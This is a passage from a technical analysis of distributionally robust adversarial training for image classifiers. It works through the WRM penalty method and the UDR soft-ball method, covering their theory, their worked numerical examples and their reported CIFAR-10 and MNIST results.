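When γ is greater than L/2, the last term is negative. At a point where the gradient is zero, the middle term is also zero, so the objective is lower at every other point. The objective is strongly concave, which means it has a single peak and curves downward at some minimum rate in every direction. Gradient ascent with a suitable step size reaches that peak quickly.

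Sinha and colleagues state the condition as γ > L because they allow any cost with a curvature of at least 1. Squared distance has a curvature of 2, so γ > L/2 is enough, as Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*.

The same calculation shows why the guarantee covers only small perturbations. At the peak, the gradient of the loss must balance the pull of the penalty, so its length is 2γr, where r is the distance moved. If the gradient has length ‖g‖ at the clean input, its length at distance r is at most ‖g‖ + Lr. It follows that

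$$r\le\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{2\gamma-L}$$

With ‖g‖ = 2, L = 100 and γ = 100, the example can move by at most 0.02, far less than the usual L2 radius of 0.5. The bound grows as γ falls toward L/2, but the example then moves far only if the loss keeps curving upward at nearly the maximum rate.

For linear regression with squared loss, *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) gives an exact formula for the surrogate. It is infinite if γ is below ‖θ‖², where θ is the vector of regression weights. Above that threshold, it is the ordinary loss multiplied by γ/(γ − ‖θ‖²). If ‖θ‖² = 1, the multiplier is 11 at γ = 1.1, 2 at γ = 2 and about 1.1 at γ = 10. A heavy penalty therefore makes robust training almost the same as ordinary training. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues make this objection to WRM for neural networks, arguing that the weight needed for strong concavity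 leaves the altered examples close to the clean ones.

L is hard to determine for a real network. A 2020 extension of the WRM paper, with Riccardo Volpi as an additional author, derives an upper bound by multiplying the largest stretching factors of the layers. If a network uses ELU activations (a smooth activation function described below) and each layer's weight matrix can at most double the length of a vector, the formula gives a bound of about 222 for three layers and 15,500 for six. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds are conservative, and that a γ above them may give little robustness in practice. They suggest a check that takes less computation, which is to compute the second derivatives of the loss at each training example. This is only approximate, because the curvature could be greater elsewhere along the search path.

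### Why the activations must be smooth

L is generally infinite for ReLU networks. A ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, and no finite penalty can cancel that jump.

With the one-dimensional loss max(0, z), a clean input at −0.1 and γ = 2, the penalized objective has two peaks, one at the clean input with value 0 and one at z = 0.15 with value 0.025. A gradient search that starts at the clean input stays there, because both the loss and the penalty have zero slope at that point. Raising γ to 10 removes the second peak for this input, but an input at −0.01 still has two peaks. For this loss, the objective has two peaks whenever the clean input is less than 1/(2γ) below the kink at z = 0.

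Sinha and colleagues also prove, building on work by Katz and colleagues, that finding the worst perturbation in a box is NP-hard for ReLU networks. Unless P = NP, no efficient method works for every such network, though the result does not show that typical trained networks are hard cases. They suggest replacing the ReLU with the ELU, which equals z for positive inputs and eᶻ − 1 for negative ones. Its slope has no jump at zero, so L is finite.

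### The training algorithm

For each training example z₀, WRM starts the search at z₀ and repeats the step

$$z\leftarrow z+\eta\,\big(\nabla_z\ell(\theta;z)-2\gamma(z-z_0)\big)$$

where η is the step size. The second term is the pull toward the clean input described earlier, and each step removes a fraction 2γη of the current perturbation. After a fixed number of steps, the algorithm trains the model on the altered example, as in PGD training.

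If the network is smooth and γ is above the threshold, the maximum is unique, so WRM meets the conditions of Danskin's theorem, which PGD training on a deep network does not. Sinha and colleagues use this to prove that after T updates, the average squared gradient of the training objective shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, down to a floor that depends on how accurately the inner search finds the peak. The floor rises as γ approaches the threshold. Training with WRM took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, similar to other adversarial methods.

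The theorem guarantees only that the parameters approach a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, not that the resulting model is robust.

### What the certificate covers

The duality theorem also gives a bound on how badly a trained model can do. For n training examples, the certificate is

$$\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)$$

With high probability, the average loss on any distribution within ρ of the true data distribution is at most this number plus a statistical error term, which shrinks as n grows. The bound holds for any ρ and γ, and for any model, however it was trained. It is tightest when ρ equals the average cost of the perturbations that the search found for the training examples.

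In the three-example case with γ = 2, the average surrogate rise in loss is 2.84. At the achieved ρ of 1.42, the certificate is 2 × 1.42 + 2.84 = 5.69, exactly the worst-case rise. At ρ = 0.25, the certificate is 3.34, but the true worst-case rise is 2.38 under an average limit and 1.75 under a hard limit of 0.5 on each example. Recomputing the surrogate with γ = 4.77 lowers the certificate to 2.38. It cannot go lower because it must cover attacks that use most of the budget on a few examples.

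The statistical error term can be very large for deep networks, and Sinha and colleagues concede that this may make the full bound impractical for security-critical use. They leave the term out of their plots. The bound for a fixed set of test examples has no error term, but it applies only to those examples.

A valid certificate also requires finding the true maximum in the surrogate loss. If γ is too small to ensure strong concavity, gradient ascent may stop at a lower peak, and the computed certificate could be below the real worst-case loss.

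Even a valid certificate limits the number of mistakes only indirectly, through the average loss. A classifier that gets an image wrong assigns at most half its probability to the correct class, so the cross-entropy loss on that image is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. A certified average loss of 0.1 therefore means that at most about 14% of images can be misclassified. If the certified loss is above 0.69, the certificate doesn't limit how many images can be misclassified.

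Comparing certificates can also be misleading, because a model with a lower loss can be less accurate. Suppose there are two classes and no allowed perturbation changes either model's outputs. One model gives the correct class 51% probability on every image, so it is always right, and its average loss is 0.673. The other gives the correct class 49.9% probability on 95% of images and nearly 100% on the rest, so it has 5% accuracy but a lower average loss of 0.660. Le and colleagues prove that reversals this extreme are possible at every positive radius for cross-entropy and several other losses. They also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks where, under their attacks, the network with the lower loss had the higher classification error.

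Chu derives certificates that do not need a smooth loss. For each distance, Chu finds the most that any training example's loss can rise within that distance, then takes the lowest concave curve above these values, as a function of squared distance in the WRM setting. The certificate is the curve's value at the budget, which is exactly 1 for the r⁴ example. The largest rise is hard to find for a deep network, so Chu replaces it with a looser score that can be computed layer by layer.

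### Experiments on synthetic data and MNIST

Sinha and colleagues first tested WRM on points in the plane, drawn from a normal distribution and labelled by whether they lay outside the circle of radius √2 around the origin. They removed points near the circle to leave a gap between the classes, which put 70% of the remaining data in the inner class. The networks had two hidden layers, with four and two units, and used either ReLU or ELU activations. For the ELU network, the inner problem was strongly concave over the training data at γ = 2.

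Since most points lie inside the circle, a robust model's boundary should lie toward the outer edge of the gap. With either activation, WRM moved the boundary further out than ordinary training or single-step adversarial training did. Its boundary was nearly symmetric with ELU but visibly uneven with ReLU. These results fit the theory, but the comparison is visual, uses a toy problem, and omits PGD training.

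The MNIST experiment used a small convolutional network with ELU activations and 15 inner steps. The penalty weight γ was 0.04 times the mean L2 norm of the images (9.21), or about 0.37. The 2020 extension calls this choice unprincipled because γ was not chosen to guarantee concavity. Even so, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training data.

In the comparison of WRM with PGD training, PGD's L2 radius was the root-mean-square distance that WRM moved the training images. All methods reached at least 99% natural accuracy. Under 15-step PGD attacks, WRM made fewer errors than the other methods for both L2 and L∞ perturbations. However, because the radius was an average, WRM could move some images further than PGD was allowed to. The attacks were also weaker than AutoAttack, which did not yet exist.

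They then raised the attack strength on individual digits until each model failed. The altered digits that fooled WRM tended to look like the class it predicted, which was less consistently true for the other models. WRM's loss was also much flatter around the test images.

The method also applies beyond images. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, they trained a controller with penalized changes to the system's state. When gravity was five times stronger than in training, this controller kept the pole up for an average of 398.5 steps out of 400, compared with 189.8 for the ordinary controller. They did not compare it with a PGD-style method, because the corresponding radius would have changed with the controller's behaviour.

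### Larger perturbations

WRM's advantage over the other methods became less clear when the perturbations got larger. With γ halved to 0.02 times the mean norm, the inner problem was no longer strongly concave for over 10% of the MNIST training data. Lowering γ further brought diminishing gains in robustness. Sinha and colleagues state that WRM is a heuristic in this regime, like the other methods.

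WRM did better than models trained with a large L∞ radius on clean images and under small attacks, but worse under large attacks, especially L∞ ones. Part of this gap could come from the mismatch in distances, since WRM was trained with an L2 penalty. But a version that penalized the squared L∞ distance showed similar trends. That version has no concavity guarantee at any weight, because the L∞ distance depends only on the largest change, so it doesn't add curvature in every direction.

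Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues more recently tested WRM-style training on CIFAR-10 with an L2 radius of 0.5. They argue that any penalty weight small enough to produce useful perturbations on such networks is well below the concavity threshold. WRM-style training took twice as long as PGD training and reached nearly the same natural accuracy (90.08% versus 90.05%), but its accuracy under AutoAttack was lower (48.86% versus 50.26%).

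They attribute some of the weakness to searching for each altered example separately. In a two-dimensional test, two points climbed to different peaks at a total squared distance of 36.6. Swapping their destinations would have given the same pair of altered points at a total of 28.0, so the penalty was larger than necessary. Their improved search moves each example to the best destination found for any example in the batch, then continues climbing from there. It raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 54.47% with the same type of penalty, but training took more than five times as long as PGD training.

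Wasted movement is probably not the whole explanation. It was already tiny for WRM-style training on CIFAR-10, and another method with about seven times as much scored 50.37%. The extra starting points may matter more, since they give each search a chance to escape a poor local peak.

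## How does the soft-ball method replace projection?

Unlike WRM, the soft-ball method adjusts the penalty weight during training to bring the average cost of the perturbations toward a chosen radius ε. Bui and colleagues call their version unified distributional robustness (UDR). UDR keeps PGD's random start and signed steps, but replaces hard projection with a pull toward the clean input that becomes much stronger outside the ball.

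### The smoothed cost

Let c(x, x′) be an ordinary distance between the clean input x and the altered input x′. A cost that equals c up to ε and is infinite beyond it makes penalized training equivalent to training with a hard limit, as Bui and colleagues prove. A gradient search cannot use this cost, however, because an infinite cost has no slope and so gives a point outside the ball no direction back. They therefore replace the infinite part with a steep line:

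$$\hat c(x,x')=\begin{cases}c(x,x') & \text{if } c(x,x')<\varepsilon\\[2pt] \varepsilon+\dfrac{c(x,x')-\varepsilon}{\tau} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This is the earlier two-slope penalty without the factor λ. The paper calls it smoothed because it is finite and continuous, but it still has a kink at the edge of the ball. On CIFAR-10, ε is 8/255 and the temperature τ is 4/255, so the slope jumps from 1 to about 64 at the edge. The penalty is 0.027 at a distance of 7/255 and 0.281 at 9/255, about ten times as much.

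The training objective has the same form as the duality theorem behind WRM:

$$\min_{\theta,\;\lambda\ge 0}\;\Big(\lambda\varepsilon+\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'}\big\{g_\theta(x',x,y)-\lambda\,\hat c(x,x')\big\}\Big]\Big)$$

Here g is the training loss, which can depend on both the altered input and the clean one. The minimization is over both the weight λ and the model's parameters θ.

### The algorithm

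For each batch of training images, UDR does the following:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel value.
2. Push: compute the gradient of g with respect to the altered input, and move every pixel value by the step size η in the direction that raises g.
3. Pull: compute the gradient of the smoothed cost at the new point, and subtract ηλ times this gradient.
4. After k rounds of push and pull, clip the result to the valid pixel range.
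5. Update λ.
6. Update the model on the altered inputs.

In symbols, one round of push and pull is

$$u=x^{n}+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla g_\theta(x^{n},x,y)\big),\qquad x^{n+1}=u-\eta\lambda\,\nabla\hat c(u,x)$$

On CIFAR-10, Bui and colleagues use ten rounds with η = 2/255, the same number of steps and step size as in the earlier PGD example. Each round needs one gradient through the network, as in PGD. The pull adds almost no computation, because the gradient of the cost depends only on the two images.

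The soft-ball method clips pixel values only after the last round, whereas PGD clips at every step. A nearly black pixel with value 3 on the 0–255 scale can therefore drop below zero during the search, and the network then computes gradients for an image that could not exist. The final clip returns the pixel to 0.

The choice of distance determines which pixels the penalty pulls back. Half the squared L2 distance pulls every altered pixel toward its clean value in proportion to how far it has moved, whereas the L∞ distance pulls back only the pixel that has changed most. Bui and colleagues use L2 for CIFAR-10 and L∞ for MNIST. They reason that most pixels in a CIFAR-10 photograph affect the prediction, while only a small part of a digit image does.

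The L∞ pull is a very weak restraint, though. The search has 40 rounds, so the pull can reach at most 40 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels. The step size is 0.01, so the other pixels can move up to 0.4 from their random starting points, even though ε is 0.3. On MNIST, then, the number and size of the steps probably limit the perturbation more than the penalty does.

### Separate steps for the push and the pull

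Ordinary gradient ascent would combine the loss and cost gradients in one step, as WRM does. Bui and colleagues found that the cost gradient was far larger. On MNIST, it ranged from −0.3 to 0.3 per pixel, about 600 times as wide as the loss gradient's range of −0.0005 to 0.0005. A combined step would pull the altered images back close to the clean ones, and these weak examples would do little for robustness. Taking the sign of the loss gradient gives the push away from the clean image a fixed size, which the pull back toward it can then balance.

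This repair changes the problem the search solves. At a maximum of the penalized objective, the gradient of the loss equals λ times the gradient of the cost. If the cost is half the squared distance, λ is 0.4 and the loss gradient is a constant 0.0005, a pixel should stop 0.00125 from its clean value, or about 0.3/255. In the example below, the UDR search moves the same pixel about 8/255.

In the linear examples, a penalty differed from a hard limit mainly by moving inputs with steeper losses further. The signed push in UDR also removes this difference, because a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient if both gradients keep their signs. UDR is therefore better understood as PGD with a different way of moving back toward the clean input than as an accurate solver for the penalized objective.

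### One pixel, step by step

This example uses the pixel from the first PGD example. The pixel starts at its clean value, and increasing it always raises the loss. As before, ε = 8/255 and η = 2/255. The temperature is τ = 2η = 4/255, which Bui and colleagues found to work well. The distance is half the squared change in the pixel.

The example checks separately whether each pixel lies outside the ball. The published formula compares half the squared L2 distance for the whole image with ε, but ε is an L∞ radius, which is on a different scale. If every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image changes by 8/255, half the squared distance is about 1.5, or 48 times ε. Bui and colleagues describe the stronger pull as acting on pixels outside the ball, which fits a separate test for each pixel.

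Inside the ball, the pull removes a share ηλ of the pixel's offset, which is less than 1% for any λ up to 1. Outside the ball, the gradient of the cost is larger by a factor of 1/τ, so the share becomes

$$\frac{\eta\lambda}{\tau}=\frac{\lambda}{2}$$

The table gives the pixel's offset after selected rounds, in units of 1/255.

| Round | Hard projection | λ = 1 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
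| 4 | 8 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | 4.9 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 6 | 8 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 10.9 | 12 |
| 8 | 8 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 13.6 | 16 |
| 10 | 8 | 6.1 | 8.0 | 15.9 | 20 |

For the first four rounds the weight hardly matters, because the pixel is still inside the ball. The fifth push takes it to about 10. At λ = 0.4, the pull returns it to about 8, and the same happens in every later round, so the result is almost identical to hard projection.

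At λ = 1, the pull halves the pixel's offset to about 5. The next push leaves the pixel inside the ball, where the pull is negligible, and the push after that takes it out again. The offset keeps cycling between about 4 and 8, so its final value depends on when the search stops. It is 4.2 after nine rounds and 6.1 after ten.

At λ = 0.1, the pull removes only 5% of the offset each round. The pixel reaches about 16/255 in ten rounds, twice the intended radius, and would approach 38/255 with more rounds. At λ = 0, only the number of rounds limits how far the pixel moves.

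For any λ up to 0.5, the pixel would eventually settle where the push and the pull cancel:

$$r=\frac{\tau}{\lambda}-\eta$$

Setting r equal to ε gives λ = τ/(ε + η), which is 0.4 here. The match with projection therefore depends on a particular combination of weight, temperature and step size. A very large weight does not improve the match. Above λ = 2, the pull is larger than the offset and moves the pixel past its clean value.

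Because the slope is low inside the ball, a pixel behaves almost as it would in PGD when the gradient changes sign. Suppose a pixel has settled at an offset of 8 with λ = 0.4, and a lower value now raises the loss. The push takes it to 6, and the pull removes only about 0.3% of that. A plain quadratic pull that holds the pixel at 8 has to remove a fifth of the offset, whatever its size, so it would take the pixel from 6 to 4.8.

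If UDR instead used the whole-image cost to test whether an image is outside the ball, it would lose this advantage. The random start alone would put a typical CIFAR-10 image outside, with a cost about 16 times ε, so the stronger pull would usually act on every pixel from the first round. At λ = 0.4 the example pixel would still approach 8, but at λ = 1 it would settle at 2 instead of cycling.

### Sign or raw gradient

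The paper describes the pull inconsistently. The pseudocode subtracts the raw gradient of the cost, as in the example above, but the accompanying text refers to the sign of the cost gradient and explains that the loss gradient is much smaller than the cost gradient.

If the update uses the gradient's sign, every pull has size ηλ, whatever the pixel's offset. At λ = 0.4, the example pixel would move out by 2/255 and back by 0.8/255 in each round, so it would reach 12/255 after ten rounds and keep moving outward. At λ = 1, it would never leave its clean value. For a given λ, the temperature would have no effect on the search, because the gradient has the same sign on both sides of the edge.

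Most of the evidence favours the raw gradient. In an appendix, Bui and colleagues write the pull for half the squared distance as

$$x^{n+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,u+\eta\lambda\,x$$

which is a weighted average of the pushed image and the clean one, and follows only from the raw gradient. They also report a two-dimensional test in which lowering τ from 1 to 0.01, with λ fixed at 0.01, made the search behave more like hard projection. The sign version could not produce that difference. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, reuse the UDR search in their own method, and their pseudocode also has a signed push and a raw pull.

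The sentence in the text probably refers to the wrong gradient, since a very small loss gradient is a good reason to take that gradient's sign. The PyTorch code is still worth checking before trying to reproduce the published results. It is in the Unified-Distributional-Robustness repository on the first author's GitHub account, tuananhbui89.

### Updating the penalty weight

After the search, UDR compares the average smoothed cost of the batch with ε:

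$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda-\eta_\lambda\Big(\varepsilon-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat c(x_i^{a},x_i)\Big)$$

where N is the number of images in the batch, xᵢᵃ is the altered version of image xᵢ, and η_λ is a learning rate. If the average cost exceeds ε, the bracket is negative and λ rises, which strengthens the pull in later batches. If the average is below ε, λ falls and later examples can move further.

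The rule comes from the training objective, which adds λε and subtracts a penalty of λ times the average cost. With the altered images held fixed, raising λ therefore lowers the objective when the average cost is greater than ε. Since training minimizes over λ, it should raise λ in that case.

Danskin's theorem allows the altered images to be held fixed in this calculation if they truly maximize the penalized objective. The signed push does not find true maximizers, so for UDR the update is a reasonable control rule without a guarantee. Bui and colleagues say only that the theorem inspired the update.

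The update resembles the one for the multiplier in augmented Lagrangian methods, but UDR keeps one weight for the whole dataset and changes it once per batch. The update therefore adds almost no computation, but it can control only the average distance.

The update also averages a smoothed cost of each distance, not the distance itself. If a batch has two images at L∞ distances of 7/255 and 9/255, the mean distance is exactly ε, but the mean smoothed cost is 0.154, nearly five times ε, so λ rises. At this temperature, one image that is 1/255 outside the ball counts as much as about 64 images that are 1/255 inside it. For CIFAR-10, Bui and colleagues use the L∞ distance in this update even though the pull uses L2, because they measure ε in L∞. A single pixel beyond the limit therefore puts the whole image outside the ball. In their experiments, λ drifted toward zero, although one might expect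 this sensitivity to keep it high.

The objective also requires λ to be at least zero, but the published update does not enforce this. A negative λ would turn the pull toward the clean input into a second push away from it, so an implementation needs to clamp λ at zero.

Bui and colleagues argue that the shared weight λ gives UDR global information that PGD and WRM lack, because the distances of many examples influence how each new one is made. That is true, but the information is a single number. Once λ is set, the search treats each image in the batch separately, and the current batch's distances affect only later batches.

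### The losses of PGD training, TRADES and MART

WRM's adversary replaces each clean image with an altered one, but the TRADES loss needs both. Bui and colleagues solve this by writing each training example as a triple (x, x, y), with two copies of the image and one label. Changing the second copy or the label carries an infinite penalty, so the adversary can alter only the first copy. The loss g can then use the clean image, the altered image and the label.

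This lets UDR use the losses of several methods, including MART, a relative of TRADES that gives more weight to images on which the model has little confidence in the correct class. In the table, p is the probability the model gives the correct class for the clean image, and q is the highest probability it gives any wrong class. The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, here the model's outputs for the altered and clean images.

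| Variant | Clean-image term | Altered-image term |
|---|---|---|
| UDR-PGD | cross-entropy | β × cross-entropy |
| UDR-TRADES | cross-entropy | β × KL divergence |
| UDR-MART | −log p − log(1 − q) | β(1 − p) × KL divergence |

The number β sets the balance between the two terms and equals 1/λ in the original TRADES notation. On CIFAR-10, it is 6 for UDR-TRADES and 5 for UDR-MART. In UDR-MART, an image with p = 0.2 has eight times the weight of one with p = 0.9.

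Mądry and colleagues' version of PGD training has no clean-image term. Bui and colleagues include one in most of their experiments, for both ordinary PGD training and UDR-PGD, but leave it out for a larger network to match published results.

Only the altered-image term affects the search, because the other term does not change when x′ changes. The term's multiplier is positive, so it does not change the sign of the gradient. For the same model, starting point and λ, UDR-TRADES and UDR-MART therefore produce identical altered images and differ only in how the model learns from them. Both need the random start because the KL divergence is lowest when the two images are the same, so its gradient there is zero and a search from the clean image would never move.

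The original MART searches for images with high cross-entropy, as PGD training does, but UDR-MART maximizes the KL divergence instead, a change Bui and colleagues mention in a footnote. A difference in robustness between the two methods could therefore come from the new search loss as well as from the soft ball.

### Later versions of the scheme

Liu and colleagues keep the UDR search and λ update but change the model update. After the search, their method gives more weight to the altered images with the highest losses, but limits how far the weights can depart from equal. They aim to reduce robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test data while still improving on training data.

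In *DRF*, Wang, Zhou and Liu apply the idea to randomized smoothing, a defence that adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input and takes the most common prediction. This defence can prove that no perturbation below a certain L2 length changes the prediction. The proof does not depend on the training radius, so they consider it natural to drop the hard limit during training.

Their search pushes along the raw gradient of the loss, averaged over noisy copies, and penalizes the plain L2 distance with no temperature. The gradient of that distance has length 1 everywhere except at the clean input, so the pull should have the same strength at every distance. If the push is stronger than the pull, the image keeps moving outward until the loss levels off. (The published pseudocode subtracts λ times the distance itself from every pixel, which would darken the whole image. This is probably shorthand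 for a step along the gradient.)

Wang and colleagues use the same λ update as UDR, but with the average L2 distance in place of the smoothed cost. They argue that a fixed weight doesn't suit varied images, since a small weight lets the altered images move too far from the clean ones to classify, and a large weight keeps them too similar for the model to learn much from them. Learning λ finds a better average weight, but all the images in a batch still share it.

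## How close do soft-ball examples come to projected ones?

Bui and colleagues prove that penalized training can match a hard limit, but their proof requires an infinite penalty outside the ball. UDR uses a finite penalty, so the proof does not apply to it.

### An infinite wall

Write c̃ for the infinite cost and g for the training loss. The result, their Theorem 1, is

$$\inf_{\theta,\;\lambda\ge0}\Big(\lambda\varepsilon+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{x'}\{g_\theta(x',x,y)-\lambda\,\tilde c(x',x)\}\Big]\Big)=\inf_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)}g_\theta(x',x,y)\Big]$$

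The right side is ordinary adversarial training. To see why the two sides agree, fix the model and take any λ above zero. An input outside the ball has an infinite penalty, so the search never picks one. For an input inside the ball, the loss minus the penalty plus λε comes to

$$g_\theta(x',x,y)+\lambda\,\big(\varepsilon-c(x',x)\big)$$

The bracket lies between 0 and ε, so the penalized value is at least the hard-limit value and exceeds it by at most λε. With ε = 8/255 and λ = 1, the gap is at most about 0.031, and it goes to zero as λ does.

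The gap may already be zero at a positive λ if every example's worst point lies on the edge of the ball. But if the loss peaks inside the ball for some examples, part of their allowed distance goes unused, and the objective approaches the hard-limit value without equaling it at any positive λ. At exactly λ = 0, there is no penalty in the proof, so the search covers all inputs and the objective can jump up.

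The best λ is near zero because λ is the multiplier on a limit of ε on the average distance, and a redundant limit has a multiplier of zero. The limit is redundant because the infinite penalty, which applies at any positive λ, however small, already keeps every example within ε.

Bui and colleagues also extend the duality theorem, because the version they build on requires a finite cost. They replace the infinite cost with a number n and let n grow. An attacker with an average budget of ε can then put less than ε/n of the probability outside the ball, which is about 0.03% for ε = 8/255 and n = 100. If the loss has an upper bound, the effect of this fraction on the average loss disappears as n increases.

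### Which limit comes first

With UDR's smoothed cost, how strongly the penalty keeps examples in the ball does depend on λ, because the penalty's slope outside the ball is λ/τ. If τ goes to zero while λ stays fixed, the slope goes to infinity, and λ can then shrink without weakening this effect. If λ goes to zero while τ stays fixed, the slope goes to zero and the penalty no longer keeps examples in the ball.

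Suppose the loss rises by 2 per unit of distance, ε is 0.5, and valid pixel values allow a distance of at most 2. Under the hard limit, the loss can rise by at most 1. The table gives the value of the penalized objective, which is λε plus the largest rise in loss after subtracting the penalty.

| λ | Infinite cost | τ = 0.25 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.40 | 1 |
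| 0.01 | 1 | 3.94 | 2.50 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 3.99 | 3.85 |

With the infinite cost, the value stays at 1 as λ shrinks. With a finite τ, it climbs toward 4, which is the rise in loss without any constraint. A smaller τ only delays the climb, which starts when λ drops below 2τ. That threshold is 0.5 in the third column and 0.02 in the last.

Both parameters can also shrink together, in which case the outer slope depends on how fast each shrinks. If τ = λ², the slope is 1/λ, which grows as λ shrinks. If τ = λ, the slope stays at 1. If τ = √λ, the slope shrinks to zero. UDR keeps τ fixed during training and changes only λ, so a falling λ moves it away from the hard limit in Theorem 1.

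The table also shows that λ = 0 is a poor choice for the smoothed objective. With τ = 0.25, every λ between 0.5 and 2 gives the lowest value. In general, λ = 0 is best only if the average smoothed cost is at most ε when the search has no distance penalty.

### Perturbation sizes on CIFAR-10

Bui and colleagues measured how far altered images were from the clean ones, for PGD and for UDR-PGD at the start and end of training. The changes below are on a 0–1 scale, where ε is 0.031. The last three columns give the share of pixel values whose change falls in each range.

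| | Mean change | Mean largest change per image | Up to 0.9ε | 0.9ε to ε | ε to 1.1ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.0270 | 0.031 | 19.7% | 80.3% | 0% |
| UDR-PGD, epoch 0 | 0.0278 | 0.031 | 18.9% | 81.1% | 0% |
| UDR-PGD, epoch 200 | 0.0301 | 0.034 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 77.9% |

At the start of training, the two methods are nearly indistinguishable. By epoch 200, almost four fifths of the pixel values lie beyond ε, but none by more than 10%. The mean largest change is 0.034, or about 8.7/255, which is less than one brightness level above the limit of 8/255.

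The share of small changes stayed almost the same, and the large ones still fall within a narrow range. The soft-ball examples at epoch 200 therefore look like PGD examples with a slightly larger radius.

Bui and colleagues argue that the extra flexibility lets the altered images reach higher peaks of the loss. The measurements do not test this because they include only the sizes of the changes, not the losses. They also suggest that the penalty allows little of the flexibility that would distinguish it from a hard limit. If the mean largest change is 0.034 and no change exceeds 0.0345, nearly every image must have about the same largest change. A method that gave each image its own radius would produce a wider spread.

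Results from Liu and colleagues suggest that the modest overshoot is typical. They trained small residual networks on CIFAR-10 at several radii, with three random seeds each. A larger radius lowers natural accuracy, so natural accuracy is a rough measure of the size of the training perturbations. At radii of 6/255, 8/255, 10/255 and 12/255, PGD training gave natural accuracies of 87.46%, 84.80%, 82.32% and 79.55%. The soft-ball method gave 86.59%, 83.87% and 81.49% at the first three radii.

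Interpolating between the PGD results gives equivalent PGD radii of about 6.7, 8.8 and 10.6 for those soft-ball figures. These radii are 6% to 11% above the nominal values, similar to the 8% that Bui and colleagues measured directly. This is weak evidence, because the accuracies differ by less than one percentage point and natural accuracy depends on more than perturbation size. Still, these results would be hard to reconcile with soft-ball perturbations two or three times as large as PGD's.

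### Three clusters in the plane

The two methods differ much more in a synthetic experiment that Bui and colleagues designed to show the benefit of a soft ball. They drew points from three round clusters in the plane, each with a variance of 0.5 in both directions. Cluster A, centred at (−2, 0), is one class and holds 10% of the points. The other class consists of clusters B1 at (2, 0), with 50%, and B2 at (6, 0), with 40%. They trained a small network on 10,000 points for 30 epochs, using ε = 1 and 20 search steps of size 0.1, and tested with an attack of radius 2. UDR-PGD reached 82.6% robust accuracy and PGD training reached 74.5%.

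They also plotted the paths of individual points during the search, using no random start and a network that had gone through one epoch of ordinary training. PGD's points stopped at the edge of the ball. In the soft-ball search, points from A and B1, which are near the decision boundary, went further, while points from B2 stayed close to where they started. A penalty should in principle behave this way, because the loss is steeper near the boundary.

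The published update should not produce this, though. UDR's signed push moves a B2 point 0.1 per step in each coordinate, just like a B1 point. The point would stay near its start only if the gradient were exactly zero or kept changing sign. Perhaps the synthetic experiment used the raw gradient rather than its sign.

These plots also include the test mentioned earlier, in which lowering τ from 1 to 0.01 at λ = 0.01 brought the search closer to hard projection. That change raises the outer slope λ/τ from 0.01 to 1. With τ = 1 and λ = 0.1, the slope is 0.1, and the paths were shorter than at λ = 0.01. The steepest penalty gave the closest match, even though no setting had a lower λ.

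For comparison, a classifier that always answers B gets 90% robust accuracy on this problem, and no classifier can do better on average. Every possible A point has a counterpart in B1 exactly 4 units to its right, and an attack of size 2 can move both to the midpoint. A classifier can be robust on only one of the two, and B1 points are five times as common.

A straight vertical boundary halfway between A and B1 would score 70%. Shifting it toward A raises the score, because B1 becomes better protected and A, the smallest cluster, less so. If the trained boundaries were straight, PGD's score of 74.5% would correspond to a boundary at about −0.20 on the horizontal axis, and UDR's 82.6% to one at about −0.63. UDR's advantage therefore amounts to a shift of less than half a unit toward A. Bui and colleagues also say that the ideal boundary sacrifices A, and their plot shows UDR's boundary closer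 than PGD's to that ideal.

Most of the shift probably comes from larger training perturbations. The best straight boundary for an attack of size 1 is at −0.40, and it would score 78.6% against an attack of size 2. With a straight boundary, then, even perfect training at a hard radius of 1 would fall short of UDR's result. UDR's 20 steps of 0.1 can move a point 2 units from its start, the full radius of the test attack, while PGD keeps it within 1. The two methods share only the nominal ε, although Bui and colleagues present the comparison as one with the same perturbation budget. A PGD run with a larger training radius would have been a useful control.

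### What limits the search if λ falls to zero?

In the synthetic experiment, λ fell to zero from every starting value, and fell more slowly when τ was smaller. Bui and colleagues describe the same decline in their general discussion of convergence. They say it happens because the examples' average distance from the clean inputs was generally below ε, and add that λ stays at zero because its learning rate is very small.

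Theorem 1 doesn't explain this, although it also has λ going to zero. The theorem relies on a wall that remains at any positive λ. In the smoothed version, the wall disappears as λ goes to zero, and at λ = 0 only the number and size of the steps limit the perturbation.

On CIFAR-10, this limit is loose. After the random start and ten steps of 2/255, a pixel that the gradient always pushes upward ends between 12/255 and 28/255, which is at least 1.5ε. Yet no pixel measured at epoch 200 is beyond 1.1ε.

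Frequent changes in the gradient's sign might keep some pixels near ε, but they cannot produce the reported distribution. Ten steps of plus or minus 2/255 always add up to a multiple of 4/255, so a pixel can finish between ε and 1.1ε in either direction only if it starts in one of a few narrow windows, which together cover 40% of the possible starting offsets. At λ = 0, at most about 40% of pixels could therefore end up in that band, whatever the network, unless some gradients are exactly zero, yet the reported share is 77.9%. If the search started from the clean image, the share would be zero.

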